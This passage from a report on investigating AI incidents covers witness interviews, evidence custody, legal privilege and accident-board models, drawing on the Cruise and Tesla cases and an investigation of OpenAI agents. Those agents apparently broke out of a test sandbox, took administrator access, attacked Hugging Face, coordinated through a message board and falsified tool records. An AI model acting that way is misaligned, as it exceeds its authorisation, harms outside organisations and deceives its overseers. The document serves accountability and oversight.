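- Accept answers only in a fixed format, such as a label, a line number and a short explanation.
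- Start a new session for each passage, so that text in one can't influence how the model reads the next.
- Add a harmless instruction to a few test copies, such as "label this passage as unclear", and check that the labels stay the same.

Sending transcripts to an outside AI service also risks exposing any passwords, customers' data or other companies' private code they contain, because the service may keep a copy. According to The Indian Express, the METR and Redwood researchers could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. Using OpenAI's own models complied with that restriction, but it meant relying on a model that had taken part in the incident.

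Investigators can instead download an open-weight model from another developer and run it on isolated machines. It may be less capable than the best commercial models, so they should test it on planted cases first. If they have to use an outside service, they should get the provider's written agreement not to keep the data, and record each transfer in the chain of custody. They should also replace every password and name with a consistent label. If "KEY-17" always stands for the same password, the AI reader can still detect that two agents used it.

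## Questioning staff who have a stake in the findings

Logs and transcripts rarely show why an engineer let a run continue or what people believed at the time. Investigators have to ask the staff, and often the people who know the most have something to lose. An interested witness is a person whose job, reputation, pay or legal position the findings could help or harm. The engineer who built a sandbox that an AI system escaped can explain its weak points better than anyone, but also has a reason to say nobody could have foreseen the escape. A manager who approved the run may fear a lawsuit, and staff who own shares in the company lose money if the findings lower the share price.

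Some of OpenAI's responders have a stake in the findings. On 27 June 2026, on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym run did not have to stop. OpenAI later accepted that "some early signals" should have led to an earlier response, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in the article, called OpenAI's failure to catch the later activity "nothing short of negligence". Responders who have read that about their own team will probably choose their words carefully in an interview. But only the people on duty can explain what they saw and why it seemed safe to continue, so investigators should interview them and check what they say.

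### How honest witnesses get things wrong

Staff can make false statements without lying. People who know how an incident ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. An engineer may sincerely remember worrying about a package server before the incident, although none of their messages from that week mention it. A witness may also play down a colleague's mistake out of loyalty, without meaning to deceive.

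Talking to other witnesses can change what a person remembers. In *Memory conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed pairs of people different videos of the same crime, each with some details that the other partner could not have seen. Some pairs then discussed the crime and others were not allowed to, before everyone took a memory test alone. Of those who had discussed the crime, 71% mistakenly recalled details they had learned only from the discussion. People aged 18 to 30 and people aged 60 to 80 were equally susceptible.

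The 71% is a share of witnesses, so it doesn't mean that 71% of their answers were wrong. The participants also had no job or reputation at risk, so the rate in an engineering team could be higher or lower. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Eyewitnesses Talk, Justice Is Distorted* summarises later work by Daniel Wright and colleagues on why this happens. People give more weight to someone else's memory if that person seems confident or expert, or if disagreeing would be awkward. All of these conditions are likely when a senior engineer explains an outage to junior colleagues. Discussion can also remind people of things that did happen, but afterwards investigators can't tell which details each person saw for themselves.

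### What Cruise's staff knew and told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what staff had known and what they had told the authorities. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator.

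The investigators could use staff messages to date much of what staff knew. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer posted in the incident chat, which then had 77 members, that the taxi appeared to have moved with the pedestrian underneath. The dragging came up at a 6:00 meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. Later that morning, staff briefed the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). They planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and then answer questions, but the internet connection was poor and nobody told either regulator about the dragging. A company lawyer had called the taxi's movement the "biggest issue", according to notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting. Some of the staff sent to brief officials only learned of the dragging "on the fly" while watching the video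 with them, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

The DMV said the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped. Several Cruise staff said the DMV had seen the full version, one agreed with the DMV, and others could not remember. Cruise's security team examined the engineer's computer and confirmed that he had the full video and shared his screen for over 20 minutes, but could not tell which version he had played. The engineer then looked at his own media player's history and said it showed he had played the full one. Quinn Emanuel also thought it more likely that he had. But the engineer was a witness examining evidence about his own conduct, so someone else should have copied and read that history.

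Staff also compared their memories. In a chat about the DMV meeting, a vice president described an exchange with the regulators and asked, "does everyone remember that the same as me". The engineer replied, "I do." A third participant remembered the DMV's version. Because the vice president had described her memory first, investigators can't count the engineer's agreement as an independent recollection.

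Another employee texted a colleague that he had heard someone from the meeting say they were lucky the DMV had missed the dragging. He later said that he had not heard this himself and could not remember who had told him. Two other interviewees gave similar accounts, but both had heard about the remark from the same person. Listing all three as witnesses to the remark would have made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

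An ordinary misunderstanding led to one of Cruise's incomplete reports. Ten days after a crash, a company must send NHTSA an update. The paralegal preparing Cruise's update asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, especially the pedestrian's condition. One replied, "Unfortunately no." He later said he had meant only the pedestrian's condition, but the paralegal took it as an answer to both questions. The report said there were no updates and again left out the dragging.

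Quinn Emanuel could not interview some useful witnesses. In mid-October, a Cruise employee had interviewed remote operators who monitored the taxi, and one described being able to "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel learned of two such operators only after Cruise cut 24% of its staff in December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. The firm also could not interview four contractors who had been at the scene. A company planning layoffs after an incident should first interview the people who were on duty.

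Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish that staff intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. Its best argument was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video the afternoon after the crash, which would make little sense if staff were trying to hide the dragging.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and accepted a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors can still pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the terms. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million in September, according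 to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). The DMV had suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars three weeks after the crash.

The admission doesn't prove that any particular employee lied. Companies sometimes admit a charge to avoid a trial, and this charge concerned a written report, whereas much of Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent concerned the meetings. Even so, the firm had not interviewed any regulators, and its finding on intent deserved more caution than its detailed timeline.

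### An interview procedure

Investigators can reduce these problems by interviewing in the following order:

1. Secure the records. Copy chats, calendars, call records and work phones as well as system logs, and save the lists of who opened which files. At Cruise, one database recorded who had opened the incident page but not who had looked at the photographs on it.
2. Limit witnesses' access to the evidence until their first interview. Someone repairing the service may still need certain logs, in which case the investigators should note which ones.
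3. Collect a separate written account from each witness before any group review. It should cover what they did and saw, whom they have already talked to, and what those people told them.
4. Begin the interview with open questions. "Tell me about your shift from the first alert onwards" is better than "Did you ignore the alert at 02:10?"
5. Show the logs afterwards, one at a time, and ask about any differences. Note when the witness first saw each log.
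6. Record the exact words of both the questions and the answers.
7. Mark each statement as seen, inferred or heard.
8. Check the statements against the records.
9. Let the witness correct the account. Add each correction with its date, and keep the original wording.

Suppose an engineer was on call when an agent sent customer files to an outside server. Part of the interview record might look like this:

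| First statement | Basis | Records | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The alert came at about two." | Seen | The alert reached the engineer's phone at 01:36 | "I was asleep. I first read it at about two." |
| "The firewall was blocking the agent by then." | Inferred from the lack of further alerts | The network gateway logged transfers until 02:20 | "I assumed it was blocked. I didn't check." |
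| "The day team had approved the transfer." | Heard from a colleague at 02:15 | No approval in the ticket system or chat | None |

If the investigators had shown the engineer the gateway log first, the engineer might have said only that the transfers continued until 02:20, and the investigators might never have learned about the mistaken assumption. That assumption explains the 20 minutes of inaction. It also suggests that the alert should show whether the firewall has blocked the transfer.

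When a witness and a log disagree, the log may be wrong, as some of the OpenAI agents' tool records were. Investigators then need a third record before they decide which to believe.

Responders can't avoid talking to each other during an emergency. More than 200 people joined or left Cruise's online incident room overnight and the next day. The evidence lead can save the chat and attendance list, then ask for written accounts as soon as the system is stable. People need to spend only half an hour writing before the first group review, and they will remember more that day than a month later.

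A company's lawyers may object to recording interviews because courts in US lawsuits are often more willing to order a company to hand over a witness's exact words than a lawyer's notes, which may contain the lawyer's own thinking. But notes leave out hesitation and the wording of the questions, and the note-taker may turn "I think so" into "yes". A recording is better if the main aim is finding out what happened. Even in informal talks, such as METR's conversations with OpenAI researchers, investigators can write down who said what and how they knew it.

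### Staff who control the records

Many witnesses are also custodians, meaning they can open, move or delete the evidence. The person who runs the log server, for example, may have more control over the evidence than the head of the company. The investigators should list everyone who has such control over each type of record, including suppliers and the owners of automatic deletion jobs.

The owner of the affected system should step aside as custodian. Someone outside the team takes over the administrator account during the inquiry, and the owner gets read-only access to a working copy after the first interview. For sealed evidence, the company can use two-person control, where nobody can delete, decrypt or move a file without a second person's approval. The two should have different managers, so that no single manager can pressure both. The software should log every access and send the log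 to an account neither of them controls.

A company can lose its whole case if custodians destroy evidence. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes how the startup AllRide left automatic deletion running on its email server during a dispute. AllRide learned in mid-June 2019 that this had destroyed company emails from before mid-March, but told the court only in August, the night before a hearing about the other side's demands for evidence. AllRide had also deleted email accounts, wiped computers and switched to disappearing messages, and the judge found that it had destroyed evidence intentionally. He struck out the defences of AllRide and two individuals and entered default against them, so they lost without a trial. Checking the deletion setting on the first day of the legal hold might have saved many of the emails, but it would not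 have stopped people from destroying other evidence.

Many companies wipe a departing employee's laptop and close their accounts within days. During an inquiry, the IT department, not the employee, should first copy the data from both.

### How Tesla's missing crash data turned up

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, crashed in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Electrek (2025), which is highly critical of Tesla's conduct, the car sent the company a "snapshot" of its video and sensor data within about three minutes, then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did after such crashes.

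About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre for a meeting that one of the company's lawyers had arranged. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a technician told the investigator the downloaded data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the computer that held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching on the computer could have started a software update and overwritten the deleted file.

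The victims' side began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it had searched its servers for two identifiers, one for the car's computer and one for the trip. It said it found neither and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla said it had already handed over all the car log data it had.

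That August, the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but a hacker advising the plaintiffs strongly objected. The two sides then agreed on how he could access the data. Working from a forensic copy, he found the snapshot within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla later admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

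Nobody has fully explained what happened to Tesla's copy. Testimony from the Autopilot team suggested that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it. Law360 reports that a Tesla software manager thought the deletion or move was accidental, but did not know how or why it happened. Perhaps someone removed the index entry and left the files on the servers, which would fit both the failed search and Tesla's later admission.

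In the Key Largo case, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence and asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against it, or at least to rule that Autopilot was defective. She did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered Tesla to reimburse the cost of recovering it. In another Florida case, a judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had wilfully disregarded orders to produce documents, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla had handed over 123,000 pages four days before the hearing on sanctions. That finding damages Tesla's general credibility, but it doesn't prove intent in the Key Largo case.

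In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay $243 million. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". This is one anonymous opinion, and jurors also heard evidence about Autopilot itself. Still, a jury might understandably distrust a company that says for more than a year that it can't find a file, when the other side then finds it. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and argued that the data helped its defence by showing that the driver had time to react. If so, Tesla harmed its own case by failing to find the snapshot sooner.

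In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting the company in July.

### Using an engineer's expertise

A failed search like Tesla's is hard for an outsider to judge. The engineers who built a storage system know where its files should be, so investigators may have to rely on them to search, but they can still test the claim that a file isn't there. As with exported logs, investigators should record the exact search, the servers and indexes it covered, and who ran it. It also helps to have the engineer run a control search, using the same method to look for a file known to exist from a similar incident. If the control search misses that file, the failure to find the disputed one proves very little. If it succeeds, the disputed file may still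 have lost its index entry, so investigators should also search by date, size and content.

Engineers can help in other ways without controlling the evidence or the conclusion:

- They can explain the system in writing, with diagrams and a list of known faults.
- They can suggest searches and experiments, which an examiner from another team then runs on a working copy.
- If only one engineer knows how to operate a tool, that person can use it while an examiner watches and records the screen.
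- They can read the technical parts of the draft report and point out mistakes. The investigators keep their comments and record what they changed in response.

Suppose the engineer who wrote an agent's permission system says a faulty update caused the incident. An examiner could test this by running the agent 200 times with the update and 200 times without it. The engineer's knowledge saves weeks of searching, but the finding rests on results that anyone can check. The examiner should also test at least one explanation that implicates the engineer's own work, such as a permission that was too broad from the start.

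### Blameless review and inquiries into responsibility

Many software companies hold blameless reviews after an outage. Staff explain what they did and why, and the company agrees not to punish them for honest mistakes. It tries to learn why a mistake seemed reasonable at the time and make it harder to repeat. An engineer who silenced an alarm because it went off 40 times a night may not mention it if they expect to be fired. The company may then retrain the engineer and leave the alarm as it is.

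In a blameless review, a company can promise not to discipline its staff, but it can't bind a court, a regulator or a prosecutor. If the promise covers managers who knowingly ignored warnings, it also protects the people with the most power to prevent another incident. Group discussion can change what witnesses remember, even in a friendly atmosphere, so they should write separate accounts first.

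The Cruise settlement shows how holding employees accountable can conflict with getting them to speak openly. Prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California listed, among their reasons for the agreement, the company's steps to ensure that the employees responsible no longer worked there. They also credited Cruise with investigating thoroughly and making witnesses available. An employee who reads that list can reasonably conclude that they may lose their job if they talk openly to the company.

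Aviation handles this conflict by separating inquiries meant to prevent accidents from those that can lead to penalties. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to prevent further ones, while the Federal Aviation Administration can penalise pilots and airlines. The law bars anyone from using the board's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and others who make or witness mistakes. Someone who promptly reports their own unintentional violation can often avoid a penalty, but the system does not protect people who report crimes or accidents.

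An AI company can copy part of this arrangement. One team reviews the incident to repair the system, and a second team decides whether anyone broke the rules. Both teams can use the logs, transcripts and test results, but the second team conducts its own interviews and doesn't receive the statements that staff made to the first. The company should exclude deliberate harm, recklessness and concealment from its promise not to discipline staff, and explain the limits before anyone speaks. An interviewer could say, "We won't discipline you for an honest mistake you describe here. We can't promise that a court won't obtain this record."

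This separation is weaker than aviation's because both teams work for the same employer and no special law protects the statements. It also takes more time, and witnesses may have to give the same account twice. After a minor outage, a blameless review alone is usually enough. If someone has died or a regulator may have received false information, the company needs both inquiries from the start.

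### Employees' own lawyers and whistleblowers

A lawyer who interviews staff for a company represents the company, and employees may not realise this. Since the Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *Upjohn v. United States*, lawyers in the US have normally started by warning employees that the conversation may be confidential, but that the company controls that confidentiality and can later give their words to the government without asking them. Cruise shared some privileged documents with prosecutors, and it published the Quinn Emanuel report even though every page carried a confidentiality notice.

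An employee who might face a lawsuit, a criminal charge or dismissal should be able to consult their own lawyer before the interview. The company may offer to pay, as long as the lawyer takes instructions only from the employee. Consulting a lawyer can delay the interview by several days and make the witness more guarded, but a witness who understands the risks may speak more freely about subjects that don't carry them. A lawyer who represents several witnesses can unintentionally pass details between them, so the important witnesses should have separate lawyers. Before any such delay, the investigators should secure the records and, if the employee agrees, a written account.

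Some people won't tell an interviewer what they know if their manager might find out. A whistleblower channel gives them another way to report it. It should accept anonymous reports, let investigators ask follow-up questions without identifying the sender, and deliver the reports to someone who had no part in the incident. It should also be open to contractors. At Cruise, a contractor photographed the trail of blood that showed how far the taxi had moved, but that information did not reach senior leaders in time.

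California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform officers and directors at least every three months. It also forbids retaliation for certain reports about catastrophic risk or violations of the law. But these protections apply only to employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so other staff must rely on more general laws. The EU's AI Act extends EU whistleblower rules to reports of breaches of the Act. These rules generally require a company with 50 or more workers to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

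Whistleblowers can also have a stake in the findings. They may resent a manager, have seen only part of what happened, or want to protect themselves before someone else speaks. The investigators should preserve the original message, ask how the person knows each fact, and look for records that would confirm or contradict the account. For example, if someone reports that a manager ordered an agent's logs deleted on Friday evening, the server's access records can show whether anyone deleted them and which account they used. The investigators may then be able to prove the deletion without revealing, or even knowing, who reported it.

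## Choosing who leads the investigation and what they may see

After preserving the evidence, a developer has to decide who will examine it. That decision largely determines which records the investigators see and whether anyone outside the company reads their findings. The table compares five arrangements.

| Who leads | Speed | Expertise | Access | Conflicts of interest | Control over publication |
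|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The responsible team | Starts at once | Knows the system best | Everything it runs | Severe, because it judges its own decisions | The company |
| A separate internal team | Hours | Good, after learning the system | Nearly everything, if senior managers support it | Same employer and share price | The company |
| A firm hired through outside counsel | Days | Strong on documents, interviews and hacking; often weaker on model behaviour | What the client hands over | The client pays and may hire it again | The client and its lawyers |
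| An unpaid outside research group | Days or weeks, while both sides agree terms | Strong on model behaviour, but few staff | What the developer agrees to | No fee, but needs future access | Depends on the agreement |
| A public body with legal powers | Slow, unless it already has staff and money | Depends on recruitment; can borrow company experts | Can demand evidence | Political pressure and ties to industry | The public body, within the law |

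The responsible team has to act first, because nobody else can isolate the system within minutes, but it should not go on to lead the investigation. If OpenAI's responders had led the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, they would have had to judge their own advice of 27 June to let the run continue. A separate internal team can take over the same day, and that is usually enough for a fault that harmed nobody outside the company. An internal team is less suitable if senior managers made the decisions being investigated, because they also set the team's budget and read its drafts.

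Outside investigators take longer to start than a company's own staff. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July 2026 and reached an agreement with METR nine days later, on 29 July. Most of the short-lived evidence disappears much sooner than that, so outside investigators depend on what the company's staff copied.

Outside investigators also have different strengths. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated Cruise, had the staff to interview 88 people about what the company knew. Three AI researchers could not have done that in six days, but most law firms would struggle to explain why 700 agents joined an attack. After a serious incident, a company may need both kinds of investigator, each working from its own copy of the evidence.

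### How privilege can keep a report private

Under US law, a company has two main ways to withhold an investigator's report from someone who is suing it. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a company, its lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

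Neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covers the underlying facts. A developer can't hide a transcript by emailing it to its lawyer, but it may be able to withhold a forensic firm's explanation of that transcript. Someone with a thousand transcripts of several million tokens each may find the explanation more useful than the files.

A 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One limited this protection. In July 2019, the bank discovered a breach affecting about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. It hired outside lawyers the next day, and the lawyers hired the cybersecurity firm Mandiant four days later. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm’s Incident Response Report* (2020), Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work. The new agreement kept the same services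 and payment terms, but put the lawyers in charge and required Mandiant to send them its report.

Customers who sued the bank asked for the report. The court applied a two-part test for work-product protection:

1. Was a lawsuit a real likelihood when Mandiant prepared the report, and not just a possibility?
2. Would Mandiant have prepared essentially the same report if nobody had been likely to sue?

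Capital One passed the first part, but it could not show that the report would have been substantially different without a lawsuit. The old and new contracts covered identical services, and the bank had first paid Mandiant from a budget for "business critical" expenses. The report also went to the board, regulators, an auditor and about 50 employees outside the legal department. A magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand it over in May 2020, and a district judge upheld the order in June.

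Capital One argued that the ruling would encourage companies to hire investigators who didn't know their systems, or to stop arranging help in advance. The concern is reasonable, because unfamiliar investigators lose time while evidence is disappearing. But under the ruling, the bank could still use its usual firm, as long as it didn't withhold the result from the customers suing it. The judge also pointed out that a company could use a different firm, a separate team or a different scope of work for its legal defence.

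Giving two investigations different names may not be enough to protect a report from disclosure. According to Wilson Sonsini, the law firm Clark Hill said after a cyberattack that its usual security company had investigated to keep the business running, while its outside lawyers had hired Duff & Phelps for the litigation. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* explains that in 2021 the court ordered Clark Hill to disclose the forensic report, which it had shared widely and used in its operations. In a later ransomware case, *Leonard v. McMenamins*, the court considered whether the report was the only analysis of the breach, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*. A company will therefore find it hard to protect the only full account of what went wrong.

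Companies can respond by writing less down. Sullivan & Cromwell advises clients to consider whether they need a report at all and, if they do, to limit its circulation outside the legal department. That limit can keep the report from the engineers who have to repair the system. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) argue in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that lawyers dominate the response to cyberattacks partly because they are thought to be able to keep information confidential.

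Lawfare's *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* calls on Congress to create a new privilege that would encourage thorough investigations and appropriate sharing of the results. Such a law could help if it protected candid analysis but left the logs, model versions and timeline available to people who were harmed. If it protected everything, those people could be worse off than under the present rules.

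Until the law changes, an AI developer can ask for a technical report and a separate memo from its lawyers about liability. The report contains the timeline, test results and repairs, and the developer should expect opponents in court to obtain it. If the report leaves out an awkward test result so that only the lawyers see it, the engineers may repair the wrong fault.

### The terms for METR and Redwood

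OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. How did they collaborate?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones in METR's July proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which is fair because many of the tasks were impossible, but it also shifts attention from OpenAI's own training to a test that others designed.

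OpenAI also set the start date at 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, and the end date at 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. The investigators could not confirm the reason for the start date because the agreement did not cover it.

The investigators took no payment but accepted free API credits, in line with METR's usual policy. They could not query the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

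Under the agreement, the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. The two sides tried to agree on how to describe each redaction, and the investigators could state at the top of the report whether they thought anything important was missing. They wrote that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Those redactions include some details of how the main model was trained and used.

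The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. A paraphrase can be accurate, but a regulator with access to both versions could check how an agent expressed a doubt and whether the investigators read too much into it, while readers of the public version can't.

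The investigators could work with the data only at OpenAI's offices, which also made checking harder. While editing elsewhere, they joined two parts of an agent's message that their analysis had split. The joined message made sense in context, but they could not go back to the data to confirm it.

### What changed between visits

OpenAI originally planned one visit of two days. It invited the team back twice, and METR describes what the investigators learned each time.

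| Visit | Data and work | What they learned | What they still doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries at first; later about 200 more transcripts and the 1.2 million entries | An initial account of the incident | How OpenAI had selected the data, and how much was missing |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with time to decode files, estimate times and trace messages | How agents reasoned about ethical limits, and how their methods of coordination developed | How sophisticated the coordination was |
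| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had | How the large joint projects developed, and that agents had falsified tool records | Small gaps in the data and possible errors by the AI readers |

The full set of board entries arrived late on the last day of the first visit, so the investigators' first draft said they could not draw confident conclusions. If they had published then, readers would have learned little about the projects the attack grew out of.

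On 3 August, the investigators asked OpenAI for broader data but were willing to continue without it if the report explained the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because it was faster. In their next draft, on 7 August, the investigators warned that the transcripts contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis, reached a similar result, and on 12 August invited them back to study a more complete set. Being free to describe the gaps probably helped the investigators get the missing data.

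OpenAI sent comments or redactions on four dates, the last on 24 August. The investigators published two days later, on the same day as OpenAI's own report. They had not seen that report, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

### The dispute over the terms

The strongest criticism concerns what happened after 13 July. In a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, said that the agents' extensive compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. His organisation took part in the investigation, so it is hard to dismiss him as a hostile outsider.

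The agreement also left out earlier events. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that in late May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. They object that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they saw. These are separate problems, because even a completely independent team could not have explained the events of 19 July from transcripts that ended on 13 July.

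Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, said in the article carried by The Indian Express that outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property. Her comparison weakens the argument that an investigator can't see a trade secret without making it public, though it doesn't show that OpenAI should publish everything.

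In reply, OpenAI said the collaboration set "an important precedent" and that it would use the experience to improve support for future investigations. METR also praised the company for bringing in outsiders while its own inquiry was still running, answering questions openly and providing more data on request. That is more access than many companies would give. This is persuasive evidence that OpenAI cooperated within the agreed scope, but it doesn't address the objection that the scope was too narrow.

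The investigators had another reason for restraint, because METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. METR acknowledges that these concerns affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

METR deserves credit for this admission, but readers can't tell which passages the conflict of interest affects. Wanting another invitation is unlikely to change a count of 1,196 transcripts, but it might change which anecdote comes first or how strongly a failure is described. Refusing a fee didn't remove this conflict, because future access is also valuable to a research group. The investigators would have less reason to soften their wording if companies could not withhold future access in response to criticism. According to Jackson and Ford, Ajeya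 Cotra, one of the METR investigators, has written that we shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in outsiders voluntarily.

### How the US accident board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US body that investigates transport accidents to prevent more of them, doesn't need an invitation.

An aircraft operator must preserve the wreckage, cargo and records until the board takes custody or releases them. eCFR's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* lists three reasons for moving or disturbing the wreckage before the board takes over:

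- to free people who are injured or trapped
- to protect the wreckage from further damage
- to protect the public from injury

Anyone who has to move wreckage should, if possible, first record its position and condition in sketches, notes and photographs. The operator must also keep its internal reports and memos about the accident until the board says otherwise.

The board's investigators can enter the accident site, copy records, question anyone with relevant knowledge and issue subpoenas, which a federal court can enforce. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the subpoenas can cover personal electronic devices. The board alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence. Its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies, with exceptions for suspected crimes.

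The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates roughly 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents and 500 other transport accidents a year, according to its *The Party System*. It handles this many cases partly by using experts from the companies involved. After an airliner crash, for example, the airline and the engine maker might each send engineers.

These companies become "parties" to the investigation, but their experts report to the board. The board can remove a party that withholds information or disobeys instructions. The NTSB says it bars lawyers and people who represent claimants or insurers from taking part, as well as anyone directly involved in the accident where practicable. The parties check the factual reports for accuracy and can propose findings, which the board makes public. They don't take part in the analysis or write the final report.

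The rules also limit what parties can keep secret. If a party carries out its own review, it must give the board the findings and mark any privileged parts. The board then decides whether the investigation requires publishing them. It can also publish confidential commercial information to support a key finding, after giving the company at least 10 days' notice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an airline can object but the board decides, whereas OpenAI had the final say on what to redact.

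In return, companies benefit from the ban on using the board's final report in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for them to cooperate. The ban doesn't cover the investigators' factual reports, so an injured passenger can use those facts but needs other evidence or experts to prove the cause.

### Where the comparison fails

An AI accident board would need developers to recognise incidents and report them, because even a team on permanent standby could not secure evidence from an incident it didn't know about. AI incidents can be harder to notice than a plane crash. OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents to an attack that had begun on 11 July.

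Preservation is also harder than in aviation, because a model service overwrites its own memory as it runs, while wreckage stays where it is unless someone moves it. The aviation exceptions still suit AI fairly well. An operator could change a system to stop continuing harm or to save data that is about to disappear, and record its state first if there is time. But a rule against disturbing the evidence would not be enough, because the operator has to start copying data at once. A useful law would require operators to have recording tools in place before any incident.

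The party system might work less well if one developer has nearly all the expertise. In aviation, an engine maker has a reason to challenge an airline that blames the engine. After the Hugging Face attack, the board could have invited Hugging Face, the creators of ExploitGym, and Modal, the cloud company that hosted the sandbox the agents used as a base. Each could have checked part of OpenAI's account, but none knew how OpenAI had trained the main model. To examine the training, the board would need its own AI specialists, or experts from a rival developer with a commercial interest in OpenAI's secrets.

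Criminal law would complicate AI investigations more often than it does aviation investigations. Breaking into a computer can be a crime, and Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. Congress would have to decide whether the safety board or the police get first access to the evidence when an agent commits the act but no person clearly ordered it. Staff may speak less freely to the board if prosecutors also want their account.

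Model weights need different treatment from a damaged aircraft engine. Supervised access at the developer's site would be safer than moving a copy to a government laboratory, provided the public body holds the hash and controls the tests. Investigators can also run a copied model many times, which gives them an advantage over air crash investigators, who cannot repeat the crash.

Major accident investigations often take more than a year, and a developer may release several new models in that time. An AI board should publish urgent findings within weeks and leave the full explanation for later.

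### Proposals and inquiries

In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports their argument that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. The proposed body could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems and work with outside experts such as METR.

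The proposal includes limits to protect developers. The body could open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger and would have to confine it to that incident. The law could protect some confidential information and give one agency priority, so that a company doesn't face several inquiries into the same facts. The trigger is the hardest part to write. If it required a death, the Hugging Face attack would not qualify, but if it covered every escape from a sandbox, a small agency could spend its time on harmless cases. One possible trigger is unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, with a quick initial review to decide which cases need further investigation.

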